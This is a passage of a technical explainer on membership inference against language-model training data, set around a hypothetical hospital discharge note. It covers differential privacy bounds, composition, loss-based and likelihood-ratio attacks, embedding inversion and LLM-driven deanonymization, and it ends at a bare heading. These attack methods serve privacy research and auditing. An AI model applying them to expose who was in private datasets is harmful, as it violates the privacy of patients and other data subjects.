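# Differentially private synthetic text as a defence against membership inference on language model training data, and the limits of metric privacy

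## Training text, synthetic text and the question of who was in the data

A language model writes text by predicting it a small piece at a time. It learns to do this from very large collections of text, some of it private, such as hospital notes, customer emails and pages whose authors never expected a machine to process them. Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the collection, using the finished model or data made with it. Differentially private synthetic text is a proposed defence in which the holder of the records publishes artificial text in their place, produced under a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the outcome.

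### Loss, and the trace that training leaves

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the right token would have scored a little higher. The size of the error is the loss. For a token xᵢ that follows x₁ to xᵢ₋₁, it is

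ℓᵢ = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 4.61 if the probability was one per cent, and zero if the probability was one. The average loss over a document measures how badly the model predicts it.

Training on a document usually lowers the model's loss on it, so attackers look for documents with a lower loss than they would have had if left out. They can compute the loss themselves if the developer has published the weights, and some commercial services return token probabilities on request. A low loss is not enough to establish membership, because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard consent form has a low loss under almost any model, while a doctor's private shorthand has a high one even after training. Training on cardiology notes also lowers the loss on cardiology notes that were not in the training data.

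In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a public model, on 10,000 educational texts. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 on those texts and 0.331 on 10,000 similar texts held out of training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the subject, and only the remaining 0.062 from membership. To separate the two, attackers often measure how much lower a record's loss is under the model they are attacking than under a reference model trained without that record. The obvious choice of reference is the model before fine-tuning.

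Seeing a document once in a large training run changes a model's predictions only slightly. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted documents chosen by coin flip. One exposure lowered the loss by 0.0221 per token compared with matched documents that were left out, which makes each token about two per cent more probable.

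### Texts as lists of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or a text. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. An encoder is a network that computes a vector from a text, and a decoder is one that writes text from a vector. When engineers train the two as a pair, the vector that passes between them is called the latent code. Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023), in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, add random noise to the latent code before decoding it. In their illustration, a request for a Thursday flight from Denver to Los Angeles becomes a request for flights to Californian cities this week. In the smaller version of BART, the model they adapt, the latent code for a twenty-token passage contains 15,360 numbers.

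Embedding a text is not enough to hide it, even though a person cannot read the resulting vector. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used two networks to reconstruct texts from their vectors. The first generates a candidate text from the vector. The second embeds the candidate, compares the result with the target vector and revises the wording, up to five times. Against one of OpenAI's commercial embedding models, the procedure recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. These were prompts of 60 to 80 characters, often in stock phrasing, so the figure does not carry over to a two-page clinical note.

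### One discharge note

Suppose a retired ferry pilot who keeps racing pigeons is admitted to hospital with lung inflammation caused by the birds. When she leaves, a clinician writes a discharge summary covering her stay, treatment and follow-up plan. The hospital has thousands of these notes and wants outside researchers to build a program that assigns billing codes to them.

The traditional approach is to remove identifiers. In the United States, the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the health privacy law, lists eighteen categories to remove, including names and addresses. In the summaries in MIMIC-IV, a large research collection that *CURA* (2026) uses for risk prediction, underscores replace the identifiers. But the list doesn't cover incidental details, such as a mention of a ferry or pigeons, that may still help identify someone.

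Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much such remnants reveal in 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. A small language model predicted the patient's sex from scrubbed notes with over 99.7% accuracy, and predicted the borough nearly as well as from the full notes. The researchers then matched the predicted attributes against a database of all the patients and picked one person at random from the matches. At best, they picked the right patient 0.34% of the time. This rate is low and assumes the attacker has the complete patient list, but it is about 37 times the rate they got by guessing the most common values.

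Outside medicine, the rates can be far higher. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 Hacker News users and gave a language model with web search a summary of each profile. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, which probably makes them easier to find than people who try to hide.

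Synthetic text appears to offer more protection, since no published record corresponds to a patient. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish text made without any real data, such as a general model's version of a typical discharge note, from text made using real data. The latter is usually more faithful to the original, but it carries the privacy risk because a generator can reproduce details or near-copies of its training records. They call the belief that synthetic data is private by nature a common and dangerous misconception. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who knows three facts about a person and searches the published data for the rest. After a commercial tool had removed the identifiers from patient profiles in medical exam questions, the attacker could still infer 74% of the information,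 partly because such tools are designed to remove names and leave the illness in place. The attacker could still infer 48% from synthetic text generated without differential privacy.

Paraphrasing does not prevent membership inference either. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, extracted key phrases from real, de-identified discharge summaries and had GPT-3.5 write new notes around them. They trained a billing-code classifier on the new notes and tried to infer from its behaviour which real notes had been used to produce them. When the classifier was trained on the real notes instead, the attack flagged members (records that were in the data) 37 percentage points more often than non-members. With the rewritten notes, the gap was still 32 to 35 points. The rewriting changed the sentences but kept the clinical content in its original order, and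 most of the evidence of membership remained with it.

### Where an attacker can stand

Suppose the hospital decides on synthetic notes. It takes a language model already trained on the web, fine-tunes this generator on the private corpus and prompts it with billing codes to write a new note for each. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement with film reviews and news articles. The hospital publishes the new notes as the release. A software firm downloads them, trains its own coding program on them and sells access to it. The ferry pilot's note has then influenced the firm's program through the generator and the release.

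Somebody who wants to know whether her note was in the corpus may have only the released synthetic notes. She can check whether any of them share unusual phrases with her note or have embeddings unusually close to its embedding. A customer of the software firm can submit her note to the program and see how confidently it assigns the codes. Sarkar and colleagues had this kind of access. An attacker who has the generator's weights, because they leaked or the hospital published them, can compute the loss on her note and compare it with the loss under a reference model.

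The hospital has some control over what an attacker can access. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard case, in which a trusted institution keeps the generator to itself and outsiders get only the synthetic data. Outsiders still differ in what else they have. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who has only the release, one who also has real notes of the same kind for calibration, and one who can run the same generation procedure on their own notes. The last attacker is strong but still does not have the hospital's trained generator.

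### The game

Researchers define membership inference as a game to specify what counts as a successful attack. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the version for a trained model. The version for a synthetic release is as follows.

1. A referee picks a target note and flips a fair coin.
2. On heads the note goes into the private corpus. On tails a different note takes its place.
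3. The referee runs the generator on the corpus and hands the attacker the release together with the target note.
4. The attacker answers "in" or "out".

The attacker already has the ferry pilot's full note and has to guess only the result of the coin flip, which decides whether the note was in the training data. This differs from extraction, in which the attacker tries to make a model output text that the attacker does not have. Random guessing wins half the time, so an attack is judged by how much more often it wins over many rounds.

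Most attacks give each note a score and classify it as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. For example, suppose an attack scores 100 members and 100 non-members and ranks all 200 notes from highest score to lowest. The top 150 places repeat the pattern member, non-member, member fifty times, and the bottom fifty are all non-members. The usual summary of such a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, the member scores higher in all 5,000 that involve the bottom fifty and in half of the other 5,000, so the AUC is 0.75.

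If the attacker sets the threshold so that only one of the 100 non-members is wrongly accused, the attack catches just three of the 100 members, a true-positive rate of 3% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold catches more members, but a third of the accusations are then false, and the attacker cannot tell which. The attack is better at clearing people, as it does for the fifty ranked lowest. Real populations also rarely consist half of members. With 10,000 non-members and the same two rates, the attacker would make a hundred false accusations along with the three correct ones.

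An attack with a low average score can still expose some people with certainty. One that ranks ten members at the top and everyone else at random has an AUC of only 0.55, yet it identifies those ten patients with no false positives. Carlini and colleagues argue on such grounds that an average is the wrong measure of privacy, and that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. In their test on an image classifier, flagging images with low loss as members was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. The OLMo 2 experiment shows the same gap for text. Banaei and colleagues used an ideal reference model that no real attacker would have and reached an AUC of 0.767, but caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

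### When membership matters

If the hospital's corpus covers every inpatient of the past ten years, learning that the ferry pilot is in it tells the attacker that she was once an inpatient, which anyone holding her discharge note already knows. Disclosing membership does harm when it reveals something the note does not. If the hospital built the corpus from patients who later entered treatment for alcohol dependence, learning that she is in it reveals her dependence, even if the attacker already has her note.

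Copyright reverses these interests, because a novelist who suspects that a company trained on her books wants membership inference to work. A defence that hides the ferry pilot's presence in the training data would also hide the presence of the novels. Neither side has much at stake when the text is an encyclopedia article that everyone assumes is in every web corpus.

Researchers still use the game as a benchmark because other attacks depend on inferring membership. An attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the data cannot reliably reconstruct it either, which Meeus and colleagues give as a reason for auditing membership first. A person whose membership cannot be inferred also keeps what Sun and colleagues call plausible deniability.

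Differential privacy limits how well anyone can play this game, whatever they know and however they compute their score. One question is whether a release made under it protects the corpus when the generator had already trained on much of the web. Another is what is lost when metric privacy, which is easier to apply, takes its place. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) describes the common recipe for metric privacy: turn the text into embeddings, add noise, and map the result back to words. The guarantee weakens as the distance between two texts grows, and the ferry pilot's note is far from most others in the corpus.

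## What differential privacy promises about membership

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that turns the hospital's corpus into a release. Nobody can confirm it by reading one finished batch of synthetic notes, because the definition concerns the probabilities of all the batches that the procedure could have produced. Researchers call such a randomised procedure a mechanism, M. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

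Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. The condition holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it also holds with D and D′ swapped. When δ is zero (pure differential privacy), no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. That factor is 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and 2.72 at ε = 1, but almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

### Removing a note and replacing it

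Differing in one record can be defined in two ways. Under the add-or-remove definition, D contains the ferry pilot's note and D′ is the same corpus without it. Under the substitution definition, D′ has another patient's note in its place, so both datasets are the same size.

A guarantee stated for adding or removing a record doubles its ε when a record is substituted, because a substitution is a removal followed by an addition. Write D₀ for the corpus with neither note. Under pure differential privacy,

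Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With a non-zero δ, the same two steps turn δ into (1 + e^ε)δ. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat a substitution guarantee as about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε. In the membership game described earlier, a different note goes into the corpus if the coin lands tails, which is a substitution. A hospital that promises ε = 2 for adding or removing a note therefore promises only ε = 4 for that game. From here on, tails leaves the note out, so an add-or-remove ε applies as stated.

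### The limit on any attack

However complicated an attack is, it ends in a rule that answers "in" for some releases and "out" for the rest. Let S be the set of releases for which the attacker answers "in". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the release falls in S when the note is in the corpus, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability when it is not. Putting these into the definition gives the attack bound:

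TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The releases that make the attacker answer "out" obey a similar limit. They have probability 1 − FPR without the note and 1 − TPR with it, so the definition with the datasets swapped gives the mirror bound:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Under the mirror bound, an attacker who correctly rules out nearly all non-members will also wrongly rule out some members. Both bounds hold regardless of the attacker's computing power, other knowledge or method of calculating a score, even if the attacker has every other note in the corpus.

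Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved the converse, that if every possible attack obeys both bounds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The bounds on attacks are therefore equivalent to the definition.

The table shows the best that any attack can do under pure differential privacy.

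| ε | Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

An attacker who guesses at random catches 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and ε = 1 limits an attacker to less than three times that. At ε = 8 the attack bound is 2,981%, which rules out nothing, so the figure in the table comes from the mirror bound. The 55% limit at ε = 4 is weaker than it looks, because it rises to 98% if the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

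The AUC column follows from the same two inequalities. Plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold an attacker might choose. The AUC is the area under this curve. Under pure differential privacy the attack bound keeps the curve below a line that rises from the bottom-left corner with slope e^ε. The mirror bound keeps it below a line with slope e^(−ε) that ends at the top-right corner. The lines cross where the false-positive rate is a = 1/(1 + e^ε) and the true-positive rate is 1 − a. The area under the two segments is a triangle plus a trapezium:

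a(1 − a)/2 + (1 − a)(2 − a)/2 = 1 − a = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

*Differential privacy and the AUC* (2014) derives the same limit by integration. The formula also limits how often an attacker can win the coin-flip game, and *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that this limit is tight, meaning that for any ε, some mechanism lets the best attacker win exactly that often. One such mechanism publishes a single bit saying whether the ferry pilot's note is in the corpus, and makes the bit true with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the bit is right 73% of the time. Each answer is exactly e^ε times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so the mechanism satisfies the definition even though it publishes only a statement about membership.

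Using only one of the two inequalities gives a looser limit on the gap between an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. *That which we call private* (2019) uses only the attack bound and gives a limit of 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε), which is 0.63 at ε = 1 when δ is negligible. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the limit from both inequalities, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 for the same ε and δ.

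How far an accusation of membership can be trusted also depends on how common members are. Under pure differential privacy, a release can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states this as a ceiling on the probability of membership after the attacker has seen the output. If there is one member for every hundred non-members, a release at ε = 1 can raise the ferry pilot's probability of membership from 1% to at most 2.6%. The ceiling is 35% at ε = 4 and 97% at ε = 8. An attacker who was already 90% sure can reach at most 96% at ε = 1, mostly because of what they knew before seeing the release.

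### What δ lets through

A carelessly chosen δ can make a differential privacy guarantee meaningless, even if δ is small. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, point out that publishing n real records, chosen at random from m, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. A hospital that publishes one real discharge note chosen at random from 10,000 can therefore claim ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001. Each patient's risk is small, but the hospital is certain to publish one patient's note in full.

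An attacker who answers "in" only on seeing the target's own note in the released text never makes a false accusation. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that, whenever δ is above zero, differential privacy does not limit the share of accusations that are correct, unless the attack must also catch members with some minimum probability. The limits on the odds of membership given above therefore hold only for pure differential privacy, where δ is zero.

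For this reason δ should be well below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/n^1.1 as an example of a typical setting, which is about 0.00004 for 10,000 notes. Even this setting would permit a mechanism that prints a randomly chosen real note two times in five and otherwise publishes nothing. *SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for differentially private text generators, uses 1/n² in one of its experiments. With 10,000 notes, that would reduce the chance of printing a real note to 1 in 10,000. Practical mechanisms mostly add noise from a bell curve rather than publishing real notes at random, and δ covers the rare draws for which the ratio of probabilities exceeds e^ε.

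### Why the guarantee survives further computation

The hospital's release goes on to other people, who will filter it, summarise it and train software on it. Differential privacy extends to all of this through a property called post-processing. Let f be any computation on the output of M, and suppose first that f involves no randomness. For any set T of final results, let S be the set of outputs that f maps into T. Then f(M(D)) falls in T exactly when M(D) falls in S, so

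Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

If f does use random numbers, we can draw them in advance. The inequality holds for each possible draw, and averaging over the draws leaves ε and δ unchanged because the draws do not depend on the private data. Intuitively, anyone holding the output of M can run f on it themselves, so any attack on the result of f is also an attack on M.

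Suppose the hospital trains its generator with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise. Here M is the training procedure and its output is the generator's weights. Prompting the generator with billing codes and sampling text is a computation on those weights, so the synthetic notes have the same ε and δ as the generator, however many the hospital samples. *TAPAS* (2022), a toolbox for attacking synthetic data, adds that the guarantee is probably loose for the notes, since sampling introduces more randomness.

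The same argument applies when the software firm trains a language model on the published notes. The training run is a computation on the release, so the model and every code it assigns have the hospital's ε and δ with respect to the hospital's corpus. The firm doesn't need a special training method or any knowledge of how the hospital made the notes. A customer who queries the firm's model to find out about the ferry pilot faces the same limits as an attacker with the generator's weights.

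Text from an ordinary generator has no comparable protection. Lin and colleagues analysed generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, trained without added noise. Under some assumptions, the random sampling of outputs provided a weak form of differential privacy, but its δ grew in proportion to the number of samples published, the same rate as for publishing real records.

The post-processing guarantee holds only if no later step uses the private records again. This condition is easy to break by accident. A hospital might train five generators and keep the one whose output best matches its real notes, or copy the exact frequencies of billing codes from the corpus into the prompts. It might also delete every synthetic note that resembles a real one too closely. Such deletion makes the published set depend on the real notes in a way that the original ε does not cover, even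 if it is meant as an extra precaution. If the ferry pilot's note is in the corpus, synthetic notes about ferries and pigeons disappear from the release, and an attacker can notice the gap. Filtering by criteria that do not use the private notes is harmless. Sun and colleagues generated more text than they needed and used such criteria to keep the better text, which recovered some of the quality lost to the noise.

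### Several releases and several copies

A hospital that needs to consult its records again can use a second differentially private mechanism, but the ε values add up. Suppose two mechanisms run on the same corpus with independent noise. The probability of any pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Removing one note changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This property is called composition. For k mechanisms that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the total is at most (kε, kδ), even if an adversary picks each new mechanism after studying the earlier outputs. If a patient's note is in two annual releases at ε = 2, the total ε for that patient is 4, and the highest possible true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 7.4% to 55%.

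Simple addition overstates the cost of many small steps. Some outputs make the note's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so the evidence partly cancels. For a small extra failure probability δ′, a tighter theorem gives a total of

ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

with a total δ of kδ + δ′. Take a hundred steps at ε = 0.1 with δ′ = 0.00001. Addition gives a total ε of 10, while the tighter theorem gives 5.9. Kairouz and colleagues worked out the exact worst case for any number of steps. Training a generator can involve thousands of noisy steps, each of which uses private records, so differentially private training would be impractical without this kind of accounting.

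Composition is one reason to publish synthetic text. If ten research groups each trained a model on the real notes at ε = 1, the total privacy loss could reach ε = 10 under simple addition. If the hospital instead generates one synthetic corpus at ε = 1, all ten groups can use it without further privacy loss.

Group privacy is the corresponding rule for repeated text. Suppose the ferry pilot was admitted four times and each summary repeats the details about her pigeons and lungs. Removing her from the data means removing four notes, and each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε. If one copy of a text has a guarantee of ε, k copies together have a guarantee of kε. With ε = 1 for each note, her four notes together have ε = 4, which again allows an attack to catch up to 55% of such patients, compared with 2.7% for a single note. The combined δ grows faster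 than linearly with k, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). Copying is routine in clinical writing, and a corpus that repeats a passage a few dozen times has no useful guarantee for that passage at any ε commonly in use.

### What counts as one record

So far, a record has meant one discharge note. Under the definition, the mechanism's designer chooses what counts as a record, and that choice sets the unit of privacy. Two systems with the same ε can therefore protect very different things.

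Language models usually train on token sequences of fixed length, which makes the sequence a convenient unit for the privacy guarantee. The MIMIC discharge summaries in Sun and colleagues' sample averaged 2,726 tokens, and a note of that length fills six sequences if each holds up to 512 tokens. If the guarantee is ε = 1 per sequence, group privacy gives ε = 6 for the whole note. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attack could then have a true-positive rate of up to 99.8%, whereas a reader who took ε = 1 to apply to the whole note would expect at most 2.7%.

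A document is a better unit when each person contributes only one. When people contribute several, the natural unit is the person, so neighbouring datasets differ in all of one patient's notes. The hospital then has to link notes to patients and usually has to cap how many it takes from each. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this level or a larger one wherever possible, but they also describe how linking data to people can fail. One person may have two accounts, and a guarantee of ε = 1 per account is then only ε = 2 for that person. An email has a sender and several recipients, and a system that assigns it only to the sender doesn't protect the recipients' secrets in emails that other people wrote. If five relatives each discuss the ferry pilot's illness in their own messages, the ε for the illness is five times that for a fact that appears in one person's data.

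Protecting larger units lowers text quality more. For example, a consortium might want to guarantee that nobody can tell whether a given hospital took part. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the best current methods for text typically need at least tens of thousands of units, and few consortia have that many hospitals.

### Facts that do not depend on one record

Suppose the synthetic notes show that people who keep pigeons are often admitted with inflamed lungs. A neighbour who knows that the ferry pilot keeps pigeons reads this and correctly guesses why she was in hospital. The release has helped to expose her diagnosis, but differential privacy has not failed, because the neighbour would have learned almost the same thing if the hospital had left her note out. The definition compares releases made with and without her record, so it does not cover what both would reveal.

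Differential privacy deliberately allows synthetic data to reveal general patterns. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the aim of such data as keeping the overall trends of the source while protecting the individuals in it. A release that concealed the link between pigeons and lung disease would be useless for medicine. Differential privacy also allows facts about the corpus as a whole to be revealed. If the hospital announces that all its notes come from an alcohol clinic, or if the synthetic notes make this obvious, everyone's ε stays the same, and the guarantee still hides whether a particular person was among the patients.

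Facts shared by a small group fall between these cases, and their protection weakens steadily as the number of records containing them grows. A disease that appears in three notes has three times the ε of one that appears in a single note, and one that appears in three hundred has practically no protection. Differential privacy sets no threshold that separates a shared secret from a trend. It also covers only what the mechanism learned from the private corpus. If the ferry pilot had described her illness on a public forum and the generator had been pretrained on the post, the ε would not account for that.

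### Two readings of a large ε

Ponomareva and colleagues call ε below 1 a strong guarantee and ε below 10 a reasonable choice. The second threshold is strange, because at ε = 10 the bounds calculated above allow an attack that identifies 99.996% of members and wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

*Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference* (2021) expresses the guarantee as the lowest error rate an attacker can achieve, where random guessing has an error rate of 50%. At ε = 1 the attacker must be wrong at least 26% of the time, but at ε = 5 the minimum is 0.67%. The paper concludes that the theoretical protection is weak when ε is above 1 and useless when it is above 5.

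The same paper states that existing attacks do much worse than the bound allows, which is the basis for the other reading. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports results for four membership attacks on models trained by a range of differentially private methods, with ε from 0.1 to 8. The AUC was close to 0.5 throughout. The theoretical maximum at ε = 8 is 0.9997, so the models leaked far less to these attacks than their guarantee allowed.

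Part of the gap comes from the worst-case attacker in the definition, who may know every record except the one in question. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses a weaker attacker, who knows a pool of records but not which half of them went into the training data. Any mechanism with a given ε is at least as private against this attacker, and it can be far more private, because uncertainty about the other records provides some of the protection that would otherwise have to come from added noise. The paper constructs a mechanism that has no finite ε, yet the weaker attacker guesses membership correctly at most two times in three.

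Another part comes from describing the noise with a single pair of numbers. *A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy* (2021) points out that fully describing bell-curve noise would take infinitely many pairs of ε and δ. For example, suppose a mechanism publishes one number and adds noise whose standard deviation equals the largest change that one record can cause. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4 and δ = 0.00005, and the attack bound for that pair allows a true-positive rate of up to 55% at a 1% false-positive rate. The same noise also satisfies the definition with ε = 2 and δ = 0.021, for which the bound is 9.5%. Calculated directly from the bell curve, the best possible attack has a true-positive rate of 9.2% at that false-positive rate, and an AUC of 0.76. This mechanism is therefore much safer than "ε = 4" suggests, even against an attacker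 who knows every other record.

Under either explanation, a failed attack does not guarantee privacy. Someone may invent a better attack, and an average such as the AUC can miss a few badly exposed people. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* shows that a mechanism can keep attackers' average success arbitrarily close to chance and still have no finite ε, because on rare occasions it completely exposes someone. The ferry pilot has more reason than most patients to worry about these exceptions, because the pilot's note resembles few others.

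At ε = 1 the hospital can rely on ε alone, provided that δ is small and a record covers what the patients think it covers. At ε = 8 it also has to show what kind of noise it added and how well the actual release resisted attack. This is because a mechanism that output whether the ferry pilot was in the corpus, and was wrong about once in 3,000 times, would also satisfy the guarantee at ε = 8.

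## How well attacks work on models trained on web text

Developers usually train language models on web text without the clipping and added noise used for differential privacy. These models have no ε to bound what an attacker can infer about their training documents, so researchers have to measure the leakage by attacking the models. The results also show how much leakage differential privacy could remove.

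### Attacks that need only the target model

The simplest attack classifies a document as training data if the model's average loss on it falls below a threshold. Predictable text has a low loss under almost any model, so two common refinements try to correct for predictability without using a second model.

One attack uses zlib, a widely used compression program. Compression shortens repetitive text much more than varied text, so the compressed size roughly measures how predictable a document is without using a trained model. The attacker divides the model's loss on the document by this size. A form that repeats the same clause has a low loss but also a small compressed size, so its ratio is unremarkable. A document that compresses badly but still has a low loss stands out, because repetition cannot explain the low loss.

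In Min-K%, the attacker averages the log-probabilities of the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. For a 500-token note and K = 20, that is 100 tokens. The attacker assumes that an unfamiliar document usually contains a few names or phrases to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the document would have raised them. A variant, Min-K%++, also adjusts for the model's uncertainty at each position by comparing the token's log-probability with the average and spread over the whole vocabulary.

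Both methods estimate how well the model would have predicted the document without having been trained on it. An attacker who can train other models can measure this instead.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) in the paper that set out the membership game. The attack works as follows against the ferry pilot's note.

1. The attacker collects similar notes, draws many random training sets from them, and puts the ferry pilot's note into half of these sets.
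2. The attacker trains a reference model on each set, copying the target model's design and training recipe as closely as possible.
3. The attacker computes the loss on the note under every reference model, then fits one bell curve to the losses from models trained with the note and another to the losses from models trained without it.
4. The attacker computes the loss ℓ on the note under the target model and divides the height of one curve at that value by the height of the other:

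Λ = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

Suppose the loss averages 2.40 with the note and 2.46 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.38, Λ is 3.3, so this loss is 3.3 times as likely if the model trained on the note as if it didn't. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same three losses would give a Λ of about 1,800. The same drop in loss is therefore stronger evidence when the loss varies less from one reference model to the next.

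The attack takes a lot of computation. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, say it needs hundreds of reference models. They also describe an offline version that takes less computation, in which the attacker trains only models without the note and checks how unusual the target model's loss would be among them. Banaei and colleagues point out that with a single reference model and the same assumed spread for every document, offline LiRA ranks documents in the same order as subtracting one model's loss from the other's.

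### Benchmarks that gave the answer away

To score an attack, researchers need documents they know to be members and others they know to be non-members. WikiMIA, an early benchmark, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, since the models under test were too old to have trained on the later articles.

The member and non-member articles in WikiMIA differ in wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that Debeshee Das and colleagues trained a classifier only on the words in each article, without access to any language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published attack on the same benchmark. An attack that does well on WikiMIA may therefore be detecting an article's age.

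Drawing both groups from one collection doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The MIMIR benchmark compares Pythia's training data with held-out documents from the same source, after removing held-out documents that overlap with the training data. If two near-copies of a rare document are both in the training set, deduplication leaves only one, but if both are held out, both remain, because the filter compares held-out documents only with the training set. The two groups then have different mixes of texts, and on some parts of MIMIR a classifier that uses only the words in the documents reaches an AUC of up to 0.86.

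Mismatched groups can also make a working attack appear to fail. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first matched members to non-members, then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. This changed the AUC of individual attacks by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib attack by 0.31.

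### Results on matched documents

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on Pythia, whose developers shuffled the training data, so the documents processed before a given step come from the same distribution as those processed afterwards. The researchers took a saved copy of the model from late in its first pass through the data and used earlier documents as members and later ones as non-members. A word-based classifier scored an AUC of 0.505 at separating the two groups, which confirms that the text alone did not reveal membership. Six published attacks, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was distinguishable from chance.

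*OLMo-Detect* reports somewhat higher figures. Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members in vocabulary and, where the data allowed, in quality and date, and they discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by both zlib, one of the oldest attacks, and an attack trained on labelled examples of members and non-members. Min-K% scored 0.66, plain loss 0.65, and the more elaborate Min-K%++ 0.56.

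Much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from mathematics. *OLMo-Detect* includes three sets of purpose-written maths problems and solutions, and the more effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86 on these and 0.59 on all the other text. Repetition explains at most part of this gap. The benchmark's web pages occurred an average of nine times each in the training data and gave an AUC of 0.62, while one of the maths sets gave 0.74 with an average of 1.5 occurrences. In both benchmarks, then, attacks without a reference model do little better than guessing on ordinary web documents.

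### Thousands of reference models

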